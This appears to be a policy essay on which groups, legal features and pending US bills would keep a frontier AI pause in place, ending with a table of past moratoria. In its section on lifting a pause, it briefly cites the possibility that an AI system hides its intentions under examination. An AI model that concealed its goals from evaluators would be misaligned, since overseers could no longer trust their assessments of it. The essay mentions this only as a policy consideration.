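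Some of the money for stricter rules came from people whom a pause would restrain. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network, though Sledge notes that the company barred the use of its donations on elections. Anthropic's chief executive and some of its researchers also gave to the network's super PACs. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of several AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A company may sincerely want a limit that also binds its rivals, but that is weak evidence that it would defend a halt to its own next model after two years of lost sales.

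### Towns against data centres

Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, set conditions for companies that want tax breaks (Merchant 2026, *A generative election*). These voters are closer to a defending constituency than people who only tell a pollster they are worried, because they live near each other, can see what they oppose, and have already won something.

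Data centre opponents are mostly not objecting to frontier AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) attributes the election results to worries about electricity costs, land use and local control. In a March 2026 poll, 65 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, with 72 percent citing electricity costs and 64 percent citing water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. The Democrat who won the Texas Senate race had called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. That exemption may soon cost $3.3 billion, according to an estimate cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

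A pause would help these towns only indirectly, by reducing developers' need for new data centres to train larger models. Developers would still need data centres to run existing models for their customers. A town that has already banned data centres also has little further reason to care what a developer trains in another state. Its residents could help pass a pause and then lose interest in it.

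### Slowing down or stopping

In a September poll, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, a view shared by 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Thirty-nine percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. A pause would start from a better position than the Inflation Reduction Act did, because neither party owns the issue yet.

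Support for an actual pause depends on the choices pollsters offer. When Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

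Support is higher in polls that ask about a single proposal. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate one until safety is proven. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, found that 82 percent of likely voters thought companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) appeared almost two weeks before the sponsors unveiled the bill, so those voters can only have judged a description of it. The share of the public that would choose a pause over a milder policy is probably closer to one-third than to two-thirds.

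That could be enough to pass a pause after a serious accident, but it doesn't show who would have a continuing reason to protect the law. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found strong support for regulating AI, but no significant difference in support between occupations. They infer that worries about losing jobs to AI are widely shared. Such widespread worry makes a law easier to pass but, by Olson's reasoning, harder to defend, because no occupation stands out as having more at stake than the rest. Lundgren and Tallberg also compare AI to nuclear power, where opinion has moved with events, so a few years without a serious incident could weaken support.

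### Eight possible defenders

A group makes a good defender if its member organisations each gain a lot, gain it early, and would lose those gains if the pause ended. The table lists eight groups that a well-designed pause might benefit. No government has tried a pause, so every entry, including the timing, is an inference from the group's incentives and from how similar groups have behaved under other laws.

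| Group | What a pause could give it | Feature that would deliver it | How soon | What could turn it against the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditors and verification firms** | Fees for checking that developers obey the cap | Mandatory audits | About a year | The prospect of more work auditing new models |
| **Makers of chip-monitoring equipment** | Sales and service contracts | Compulsory monitoring of large data centres | A year or more | Falling chip sales, if chipmakers also make the monitors |
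| **Insurers** | Premiums and fewer large claims | Liability for AI harms, with compulsory insurance | One to two years | The prospect of insuring a larger AI industry |
| **Firms that build on permitted models** | Products that last longer before a new model replaces them | Licences that guarantee access to existing models | Immediately | Demand for better models, especially if foreign rivals have them |
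| **Developers behind the frontier** | Time to catch up | A fixed capability cap | Immediately | Reaching the cap |
| **Workers facing automation** | Slower job losses and some income | A fund or dividend paid for by licence fees | Months, if the law itself provides the money | Job losses caused by existing systems |
| **Publicly funded safety researchers** | Grants and access to models | A research fund that lasts several years | About a year | Better-paid jobs with developers, or a need to study stronger models |
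| **Regulators' own staff** | Jobs and authority | A budget paid for by fees | As soon as the agency hires them | Hostile leadership, or the hope of a later job in the industry |

### Auditors would defend audits

Of the eight, auditors depend most obviously on the law for their income. They are service providers, like the hospitals and insurers that help protect Medicaid. The closest precedent is probably the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It made listed companies pay an outside auditor to examine their financial controls. Companies complained about the cost, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest ones. In 2012 it exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years. The audit industry objected both times and lost. But larger companies still have to pay for these audits, so the core of the requirement has survived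 for more than twenty years.

Providers with smaller stakes have been less successful defenders. Thousands of Texas garages used to do the yearly safety inspections that the state required for cars. Their owners lobbied to keep the requirement, but the state ended it for most private vehicles in 2025. Drivers disliked paying for inspections, and there were many more drivers than garages.

Auditors would also have a reason to want an AI pause replaced, because it would stop the supply of new models to audit. They could probably earn more under a licensing law that let developers release new models once an auditor approved them, so they might lobby to replace the pause with one. The public might well agree. Quinnipiac University found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

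Legislators could reduce the conflict by paying auditors for each data centre they inspect every year rather than for each model they approve. They could also put developers' fees into a common fund and have the regulator assign auditors, so that developers could not hire the most lenient firm. Neither measure by itself would make an auditor prefer a strict cap to a loose one.

Makers of chip-monitoring equipment might have a stronger interest in strict rules. Their devices would record how much computing a group of chips was doing, or where the chips were, so that inspectors could detect a forbidden training run. Like the chemical companies with new refrigerants to sell, a company with a better monitor would gain if the regulator required more accurate monitoring.

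But every refrigerator needed refrigerant, while data centre operators would buy monitors only because the rules required them. Once every large site had one, sales would fall unless the rules also required regular replacement. The monitors would take time to design and test, so their makers might have no sales to defend in the first year. Governments could pay for the development before a pause began. They would do better to buy from specialist firms than from chip designers, which could lose much more from weaker demand for chips than they earned from monitors.

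### Why insurers once defended airbags

Insurers have defended a safety rule against a powerful industry before. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule, issued under the 1966 auto safety law, that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. State Farm and other insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified the cancellation. The government issued a new version of the rule the next year. The insurers were large and well organised, and they could afford a long lawsuit.

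Auto insurers were also already paying for people injured in crashes, so every injury an airbag prevented saved them money. An AI insurer would have the same incentive only if courts held developers liable for the harm their systems cause and the law made developers insure against it. Even then, the incentive would be strongest for moderate, frequent harms such as fraud or software failures. Existing systems, which a pause would leave in use, could cause most of those harms.

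The worst disasters would affect an insurer's decisions much less. An insurer can't lose more than everything it has, so a loss of ten times its assets is no worse for it than a loss that just bankrupts it. Insurers might therefore fight for audits, monitoring and incident reporting but do little to defend the cap itself. That would still help prevent erosion, because a cap is hard to enforce without records of what developers are doing.

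### Companies that could live with a cap

A company that sells legal or medical software built on an existing AI model risks the next model making its product unnecessary. A pause would remove that risk for a time. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* is an informal discussion in which a supporter of a pause and antra, a contributor at Anima Labs, make opposite predictions about its effects. The supporter expected a cap on the largest models to let small companies flourish with more specialised products. antra expected rent-seekers and businesses threatened by AI to join the cause, while the most competent lobbyists worked for whatever was most profitable.

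Both could happen, but neither would necessarily produce a reliable defender. Mortgage lenders, for example, defended the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rules but not its funding. A software company would have even less reason to defend a pause, because its product would keep working after the pause ended and might improve with a better model. Guaranteed access to existing models, at prices that developers could not suddenly raise, might at least keep such companies from joining the campaign for repeal. That would be valuable because these companies have a great many users.

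Developers behind the frontier would gain more at first. Suppose a cap stops the leader and a rival needs eighteen months to catch up. The rival has a reason to support the cap until it catches up, but then it has much the same reason as the leader to want the cap lifted. Its support would be strongest just after the law passed, when public attention would probably be high anyway, and would run out around the time it was needed to keep the pause in place. A developer that doubted it could ever win the race might remain an ally for longer.

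### Workers with unions behind them

Unlike most of these groups, some workers facing automation already have large organisations. The American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors gave money to Guardrails Alliance, according to Gage. Workers also have public sympathy. About eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise protecting workers from AI's effects, and Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70 percent expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

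A frontier pause might disappoint workers who fear losing their jobs to AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. A cap on the most capable general systems might not stop companies from deploying them. Employers could also keep finding new uses for the models they already had. A worker who lost a job to AI in the second year of a pause could reasonably conclude that the pause had failed.

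A fund for displaced workers would give unions something more definite to protect. The money would have to come automatically from licence fees, rather than depend on a later vote as the airline workers' payments did. The fund should also end if the pause is lifted, so that unions protecting the fund would also have to protect the pause.

Unions would probably not all agree about a pause. Construction union members turned out to support the battery plant in Michigan, and such members elsewhere could lose work if developers built fewer data centres. Teachers and writers could support a pause while electricians opposed it. Unions that represent both kinds of worker might not take a side.

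### People who believe in the work

Several employees of AI companies endorsed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that included a pause (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). One was a safety researcher at OpenAI, and another was a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thought the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. The bill would restrict their own employers, so money can't explain their support, any more than it explains donations to environmental groups.

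A public research fund would let more safety researchers work without depending on developers for their salaries. Universities, which exist in every state, would then have grants to protect. The fund would take about a year to set up, and short grants would give researchers little security. Some researchers would still come to oppose parts of the pause, because they would need an exemption to build the stronger systems they wanted to study. Others might become reluctant to say that the problem was solved.

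The regulator's own staff would be in place earlier, and officials have sometimes been among a law's main defenders, as they were at Social Security and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But staff at the Civil Aeronautics Board helped dismantle its controls because they had concluded that the controls did harm.

A pause regulator would therefore need to hire and keep people who thought the danger was real. Keeping them could be difficult, since developers would pay much more for the same skills. Officials who expected to work for a developer later would also have a reason not to offend it. Fees could pay for higher salaries, but a hostile president could still appoint a head who told the staff to do nothing.

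### A hypothetical comparison of stakes

How hard each group would fight depends partly on how much it stands to gain or lose. In an example with invented figures, a pause costs four developers $10 billion a year each in lost profit, after subtracting what they save by not training larger models. Forty audit firms share $2 billion a year in fees and keep a tenth as profit. The government collects $5 billion a year in licence fees and divides it equally among 250 million adults.

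| Hypothetical group | Members | Total yearly stake | Yearly stake per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers** | 4 | $40 billion | $10 billion |
| **Auditors** | 40 | $200 million | $5 million |
| **Adults who receive a dividend** | 250 million | $5 billion | $20 |

Suppose a campaign to lift the pause costs $100 million a year, roughly what Leading the Future started with. A developer that succeeded would gain a hundred times that every year, so by Olson's reasoning any of the four developers would pay for the whole campaign alone. Defending the pause on the same scale would take the entire profit of twenty of the forty audit firms. No single firm would pay for it, and each would be tempted to leave the expense to the others.

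If everyone spent 1 percent of their stake, the developers would have $400 million and the auditors $2 million. If audit fees were five times higher, the developers would still outspend the auditors by 40 to 1. The assumed loss to developers could be much too high, but even at $1 billion each, they would outspend the auditors by 20 to 1 at the original fees. One percent is not an unreasonably high assumption. All the AI super PACs together spent less in the 2026 elections than 1 percent of one developer's yearly stake in this example.

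The dividend is worth 25 times the auditors' profit in total, but it would probably create fewer active defenders. A person who stands to lose $20 a year has little reason to spend an evening following a debate about capability thresholds. The payment would also be even easier to overlook than Canada's carbon rebates.

A larger dividend can create a group of voters who defend it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, often $1,000 or more. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80 percent of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to balance the state budget. Even so, since 2016 the state has paid less than the original formula would provide. To give 250 million adults $1,000 each, the government would need $250 billion a year, more than six times what the four developers lose in the example. It could hardly raise that much from companies whose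 growth the pause was stopping.

If the dividend came from a share of AI companies' revenue, recipients would get more when those companies sold more, and they might want the pause lifted. Legislators could avoid this by funding the dividend from sales of computing permits, which would be worthless without the cap. But recipients would still be defending their payment, so they would have no reason to object if the regulator loosened other rules without reducing it.

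Money does not always decide these fights, as Leading the Future found in the 2026 election. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and lobbyists have less influence when many people are paying attention. The developers' advantage would matter more in a quiet year, when a regulator was deciding whether to exempt a research model and almost nobody else had heard about it.

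Auditors might do most good in such a year by supplying evidence. An audit firm could not outspend a developer, but if it found a training run above the cap and could publish the result, unions, insurers and journalists would have something to act on. Ralph Nader had little money and no organisation of motorists behind him, but he had evidence about the design of cars. It is uncertain whether auditors would risk publishing such a finding about a company whose fees paid their salaries. They would probably be more willing if someone other than the developers chose and paid them.

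## Which legal and institutional features would protect a pause, and do current bills have them?

If only one official can act on an auditor's evidence of a forbidden training run, opponents of the pause need to win over only that official. Legislators can protect a pause by spreading the power to enforce it, securing its funding and making it harder to end without a public vote. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward five main proposals that would pause some part of AI development or regulate it closely. None combines a pause with most of these protections.

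### Where the regulator sits

The agency that runs a pause would be easier to influence if it also had the job of promoting the AI industry. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both regulated and promoted nuclear power, under the supervision of a joint committee of Congress that favoured the technology. In 1974 Congress moved the regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in 1977 it took away the joint committee's power over legislation. Critics of nuclear power could then appeal to other committees. This reorganisation is a closer model for a pause than the abolition of the Civil Aeronautics Board, because nuclear power still needed a regulator. But its effect is hard to measure, since construction costs were already rising and the Three Mile Island accident followed in 1979.

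Opponents who lose in one forum also try others, as power companies did when they challenged the acid-rain rules in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. A regulator that halted frontier AI under a vaguely worded power could easily lose such a case, so the statute should explicitly authorize it to order a halt.

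Congress has often tried to protect regulators from the president by creating commissions whose members can be dismissed only for cause. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without giving a cause, and that year the Supreme Court let him remove members of other commissions while their lawsuits continued. A commission therefore offers less protection than it once did. An office without a founding statute offers even less protection. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it and changed its mission without needing a vote in Congress.

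### Paying for enforcement

Congress can weaken an agency that depends on yearly appropriations by cutting its budget, without voting on the law it enforces. The Consumer Product Safety Commission lost nearly half its staff in the 1980s, although its main statute stayed in force. A large sum paid in advance is not much safer. The Inflation Reduction Act gave the Internal Revenue Service nearly $80 billion over about ten years, and by March 2025 Congress had taken back about half of it. A permanent source of revenue is harder to remove, but a hostile director can decline to request the money, as happened at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

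Drug regulation suggests how to make companies want a well-funded regulator. Drug companies can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and in the 1980s approval often took more than two years. In 1992 the companies accepted a law that charges them fees, which the agency used to hire more reviewers. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the industry negotiates with the agency over how fast it will review drugs. A pause regulator would be safer with fees that never needed renewal. AI developers would have a reason to support its budget only if they couldn't resume work until it had done its job.

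### Starting early

A long gap between a law's passage and its start gives opponents time to attack it before anyone has a stake in keeping it. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, then postponed its start from February to June 2026. The state replaced the law in May 2026 (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026, *Between Niti and Nyaya*), so the original version never took effect. Congress likewise postponed the federal tax on expensive health plans twice, then repealed it before anyone had paid it.

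The acid-rain cap took effect more than four years after it passed, which is evidence that a law can survive a long delay. Power companies used the time to sign contracts for cleaner coal and install equipment, so they had already spent money on complying when the cap began to apply. Developers facing a pause would have nothing similar to install, and would be more likely to use the time to train the strongest systems they could before the deadline.

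### Both parties, and more than one enforcer

Support from both parties makes repeal less likely when control of Congress changes. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 by 89 votes to 10, and neither party has repealed them. The tax reform of 1986 and the Medicare law of 1988 also passed by wide margins but did not last.

A wide margin in Congress also doesn't force a president to enforce a law. In April 2024 large majorities of both parties voted to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it and repeatedly extended that order. The app was still running a year after the deadline, when its owner completed a deal for the American business. Congress had let only the Attorney General, who works for the president, enforce the ban.

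Congress can avoid this problem by letting states and private parties go to court as well. When the Environmental Protection Agency declined to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, Massachusetts and eleven other states sued. They won in the Supreme Court in 2007, and the agency later issued the rules. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish an agency's duty from a right that an affected person can invoke. They cite a review of 45 AI requirements for federal agencies, which could verify compliance with fewer than 40 percent of them. The agencies may have met some of the others without leaving a public record, but an outsider with no right to sue could not have forced them to act.

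A right to sue violators would be harder to create for a pause than for limits on river pollution. Federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury, even when Congress has authorized the suit, and someone who only fears a future disaster may not have one. A rival developer would have a stronger claim, since it loses business if it obeys the pause while a competitor violates it. Congress could let developers sue one another and let state attorneys general seek penalties.

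Effective lawsuits can provoke a federal law against them. After dozens of cities sued gun manufacturers, Congress barred most such suits in 2005. A pause that relied on private lawsuits would also need supporters to defend the right to sue.

### Conditions for lifting

Published conditions for lifting a pause let outsiders tell whether officials have ended it early. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power plants until the federal government approved a working method of permanently disposing of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, and it was still in force in 2025. The industry could not satisfy the condition by lobbying state officials, because it required a federal decision and a working technology. But legislators can repeal a condition before it is met. Wisconsin, Kentucky and West Virginia repealed similar laws between 2016 and 2022, although the country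 still had no permanent disposal site for reactor waste.

Judging whether a new AI system is safe takes more discretion than checking whether a disposal site exists. A pause law should therefore name who decides, require them to publish their reasons, and make the developer prove that the system is safe.

An expiry date would let opponents end the pause without winning a vote. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic rifles for ten years. The ban lapsed in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it, though polls found that most Americans wanted to keep it. If the law instead required a review every few years, Congress would have to look at new evidence, but the pause would continue unless Congress voted to end it.

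### Partners abroad

Other governments can best defend a joint pause when they have leverage, as the ozone treaty's members did through its trade rules. Partners without leverage can do little more than object. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet missile defences for thirty years, but in 2002 the United States withdrew on six months' notice over Russia's objections. Congress can make withdrawal harder. A law passed in December 2023 bars the president from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, though no court has ruled on it.

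China may be the most important partner for passing a pause but not the one best able to protect it. Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of one of the pause bills, told reporters that some people in the tech industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said they could support slowing down if other countries did too, according to a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). An agreement with China would answer that objection when Congress voted on a pause and whenever developers later asked to lift it.

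But if the United States broke the agreement, China's most obvious response would be to resume its own development, which would add to the danger. The Netherlands and Taiwan could instead cut off America's supply of the most advanced chips, because a Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print them and a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them. But Taiwan might be unwilling to do so because it depends on American military support.

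A treaty also lets opponents cite any suspected cheating abroad as a reason to leave. The United States left its intermediate-range missile treaty with Russia in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. The current administration would be reluctant to join an AI treaty anyway. Roll Call reports that in September Trump again told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

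### Two bills that would pause something

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, would impose an immediate federal moratorium on AI data centres. The moratorium would last until national safeguards ensured that AI was safe and effective, that workers shared in the economic gains, and that AI did not raise electricity prices or harm communities or the environment. It would slow frontier development by limiting how much computing power developers could add, but would not stop it, because developers could still train stronger systems in the data centres they already had.

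The bill's conditions are so broad that people could argue for years about whether the country had met them. For example, it is hard to measure whether workers have shared fairly in the gains from AI. But this bill already has a larger constituency than the others. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities with their own moratoriums by March, and twelve states considering one. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sanders has also found common ground with Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, in opposing data centres.

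The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to a frontier AI pause. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work on a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. Their September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presented it as holding Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their earlier promises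 to stop if safety fell behind.

The bill would allow the pause to end once the agency had taken the required steps, even if no one had learned more about the safety of stronger systems. A president who disliked the pause could appoint someone to write lenient rules quickly. Supporters of the pause would then have to persuade a court that the rules failed to ensure safe development, which is the bill's aim. The permanent ban would remain, but it would apply only to systems that officials were willing to call superintelligent.

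The definition of superintelligence could also be too broad. It covers any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Axios reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the ban might cover a product that people were already using. The agency's tasks would include supervising the destruction of superintelligent systems. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but a definition that clearly excluded existing models would make it much harder for opponents to tell users they were about to lose those models.

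Some likely defenders have also withheld full support. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that a more measured approach was necessary.

### Three bills that would test, license or limit the pace

The other three bills would let development continue under supervision. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

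Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. But a rule about release would not by itself stop a company from training a stronger model and using it internally.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it relies on independent verification organisations to assess developers. The original July version, which Trahan wrote with Republican Representative Jay Obernolte, would have required verification for developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on development over three years, according to the Foundation for American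 Innovation. Each developer could choose its own licensed verifier. If the verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

The July bill also set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A single violation that lasted a year would therefore cost at most $365 million. That might persuade a company to file its reports, but it would do little to enforce a pause that cost the company billions a year.

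The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The bill would also let CAISI make developers accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as computing power. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

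A strict enough bound might amount to a pause, but CAISI could choose not to set one. It could also loosen a bound later without a vote in Congress. Developers would probably argue in court that the power to limit the rate of growth does not include the power to stop it.

Narrower bills are also circulating. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill from one Democrat and one Republican that would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The bill would make an emergency halt practical but would not order one. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government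 to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and likely to forestall stronger regulation.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. By mid-September, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Every unpassed bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

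### The bills side by side

The table compares the five main proposals. A dash means that the sponsors' published summaries and Hashim and colleagues' comparison mention no such feature.

| | Data Center Moratorium Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main effect** | Pauses AI data centres | Bans superintelligence; pauses advanced development | Tests models, sets standards, allows limits on pace | Licenses models before release | Requires outside verification |
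| **Regulator** | — | New cabinet-level agency | New regulator in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce |
| **Funding outside yearly appropriations** | — | — | — | — | — |
| **States and lawsuits** | — | — | Stronger state laws stand; developers liable to third parties | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand |
| **Start** | Immediate | Immediate | Emergency orders almost at once; most measures after 18 months | — | — |
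| **Sponsors** | An independent and a Democrat | An independent and a Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | Led by a Democrat |
| **Conditions for lifting a pause** | Safeguards on safety, workers, prices and the environment | Agency running, with rules in place | No standing pause | No standing pause | No standing pause |
| **Foreign partners** | No exports of AI computing equipment to countries without safeguards | Policy of seeking international agreements and using export controls | — | — | — |
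| **Paid or formal roles for outsiders** | — | Expert advisory board | — | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |

The two pause bills would start a pause immediately, set conditions for lifting it, and include measures to influence other countries. But neither has a Republican sponsor or would create paid work for outside groups. The other three bills leave room for states to act. Two of them would also create an industry of verifiers, but it would check new models rather than monitor a pause. No bill has an announced source of funding outside annual appropriations, although Congress could add one to any of them.

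All three supervisory bills also put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. The old Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it. The separate agency that Sanders and Casar propose would avoid this conflict, though the president could still choose and dismiss its head.

The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay before most of its measures take effect is a serious weakness, although the Commerce Secretary could stop a plainly dangerous model almost immediately. If the law passed in August 2027, the delayed measures would begin in February 2029, a few weeks after a new president took office, and the new administration would decide how to start them. Opponents could campaign against the law throughout the 2028 election, before most of the people it would employ had jobs to defend.

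Some delay is reasonable. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that a proposed requirement for tests before release would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. CAISI would first need to hire staff and build tools. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would instead stop advanced development while the new agency gets ready. Developers would then want Congress to fund the agency quickly, as drug companies wanted more reviewers. Under the SAFE AI Act, each month of delay would give developers another month to work without most of the new rules.

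The choice between government and private testing also involves a trade-off. Government evaluators would not depend on developers for their income, but private verifiers could lobby and would still exist if a president told federal staff to stop work. Supporters of private verification think it would adapt faster. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which advocates private verification, wants verifiers to compete in a market and be accountable for real-world results, according to Capitol Releases. But the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers, and suggests that with so few, government assessment could be faster and more independent. Liability rules would also give victims' lawyers something to defend, though it would be the right to sue rather than any limit on development.

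The protection for stronger state laws is recent. A draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought this made the draft worse than no law. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), groups ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate to keep the states' powers. These groups existed before any of the bills, so they could defend those powers from the start. Still, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that regulation of frontier models is converging on published safety frameworks, which fall far short of a state pause.

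Milder bills have won support from both parties more easily. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had four cosponsors from both parties, besides Obernolte and Trahan, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, but Trahan is still talking to him about it. The SAFE AI Act is stronger and has one Republican sponsor. Maloy supports it because it offers clear rules for companies, outside checks on their work and freedom for Utah to set its own safeguards, according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Sponsors of a pause could offer outside checks and freedom for states without weakening the halt.

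Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Some auditors may therefore have work before Congress passes any legislation, and they will have income and expertise to protect when it next debates AI. But until a statute requires the audits, the White House can cancel the requirement without Congress.

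## Could a pause become too hard to lift?

Any feature that stops developers from ending a pause too early could also stop the public from ending it once the danger has passed. If researchers learned to control stronger AI systems, but auditors and unions stood to lose income when developers went back to work, the pause might continue for years without making anyone safer. More capable AI could speed up medical research, so some people might die waiting for treatments that the pause had delayed.

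### Moratoria that ended and moratoria that stayed

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett divided past moratoria into those that soon ended and those that became indefinite bans. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years.

He gave several reasons why a temporary pause might be extended by default. An AI system might hide its intentions even under close examination, so if a law required developers to prove their systems safe, they might be unable to do so for decades. People with other motives, such as fear of losing their jobs, could take over the pause. Chips would keep improving, so developers could train much stronger systems as soon as the pause ended. The longer the pause lasted, the larger that jump would be, and the more governments would hesitate to allow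 it.

His main examples are checked in the table. Gain-of-function research can make a virus more dangerous or more contagious, and germline editing changes genes that children inherit.

| Moratorium | Barnett's view | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA research, 1974** | Ended | Scientists agreed on safety rules in 1975 and resumed most experiments |
| **Consumer genetic tests, 2013** | Ended | US regulators stopped one company's health reports, then approved some of them from 2015 |
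| **Gain-of-function research, 2014** | Ended | The US government resumed funding in 2017, paused it in 2025 and banned it for dangerous experiments in 2026 |
| **Nuclear tests, 1958** | Stayed | The Soviet Union and the United States resumed testing in 1961; a 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests |
| **German nuclear power, 2011** | Stayed | A three-month halt became a phase-out, and the last reactors closed in 2023 |
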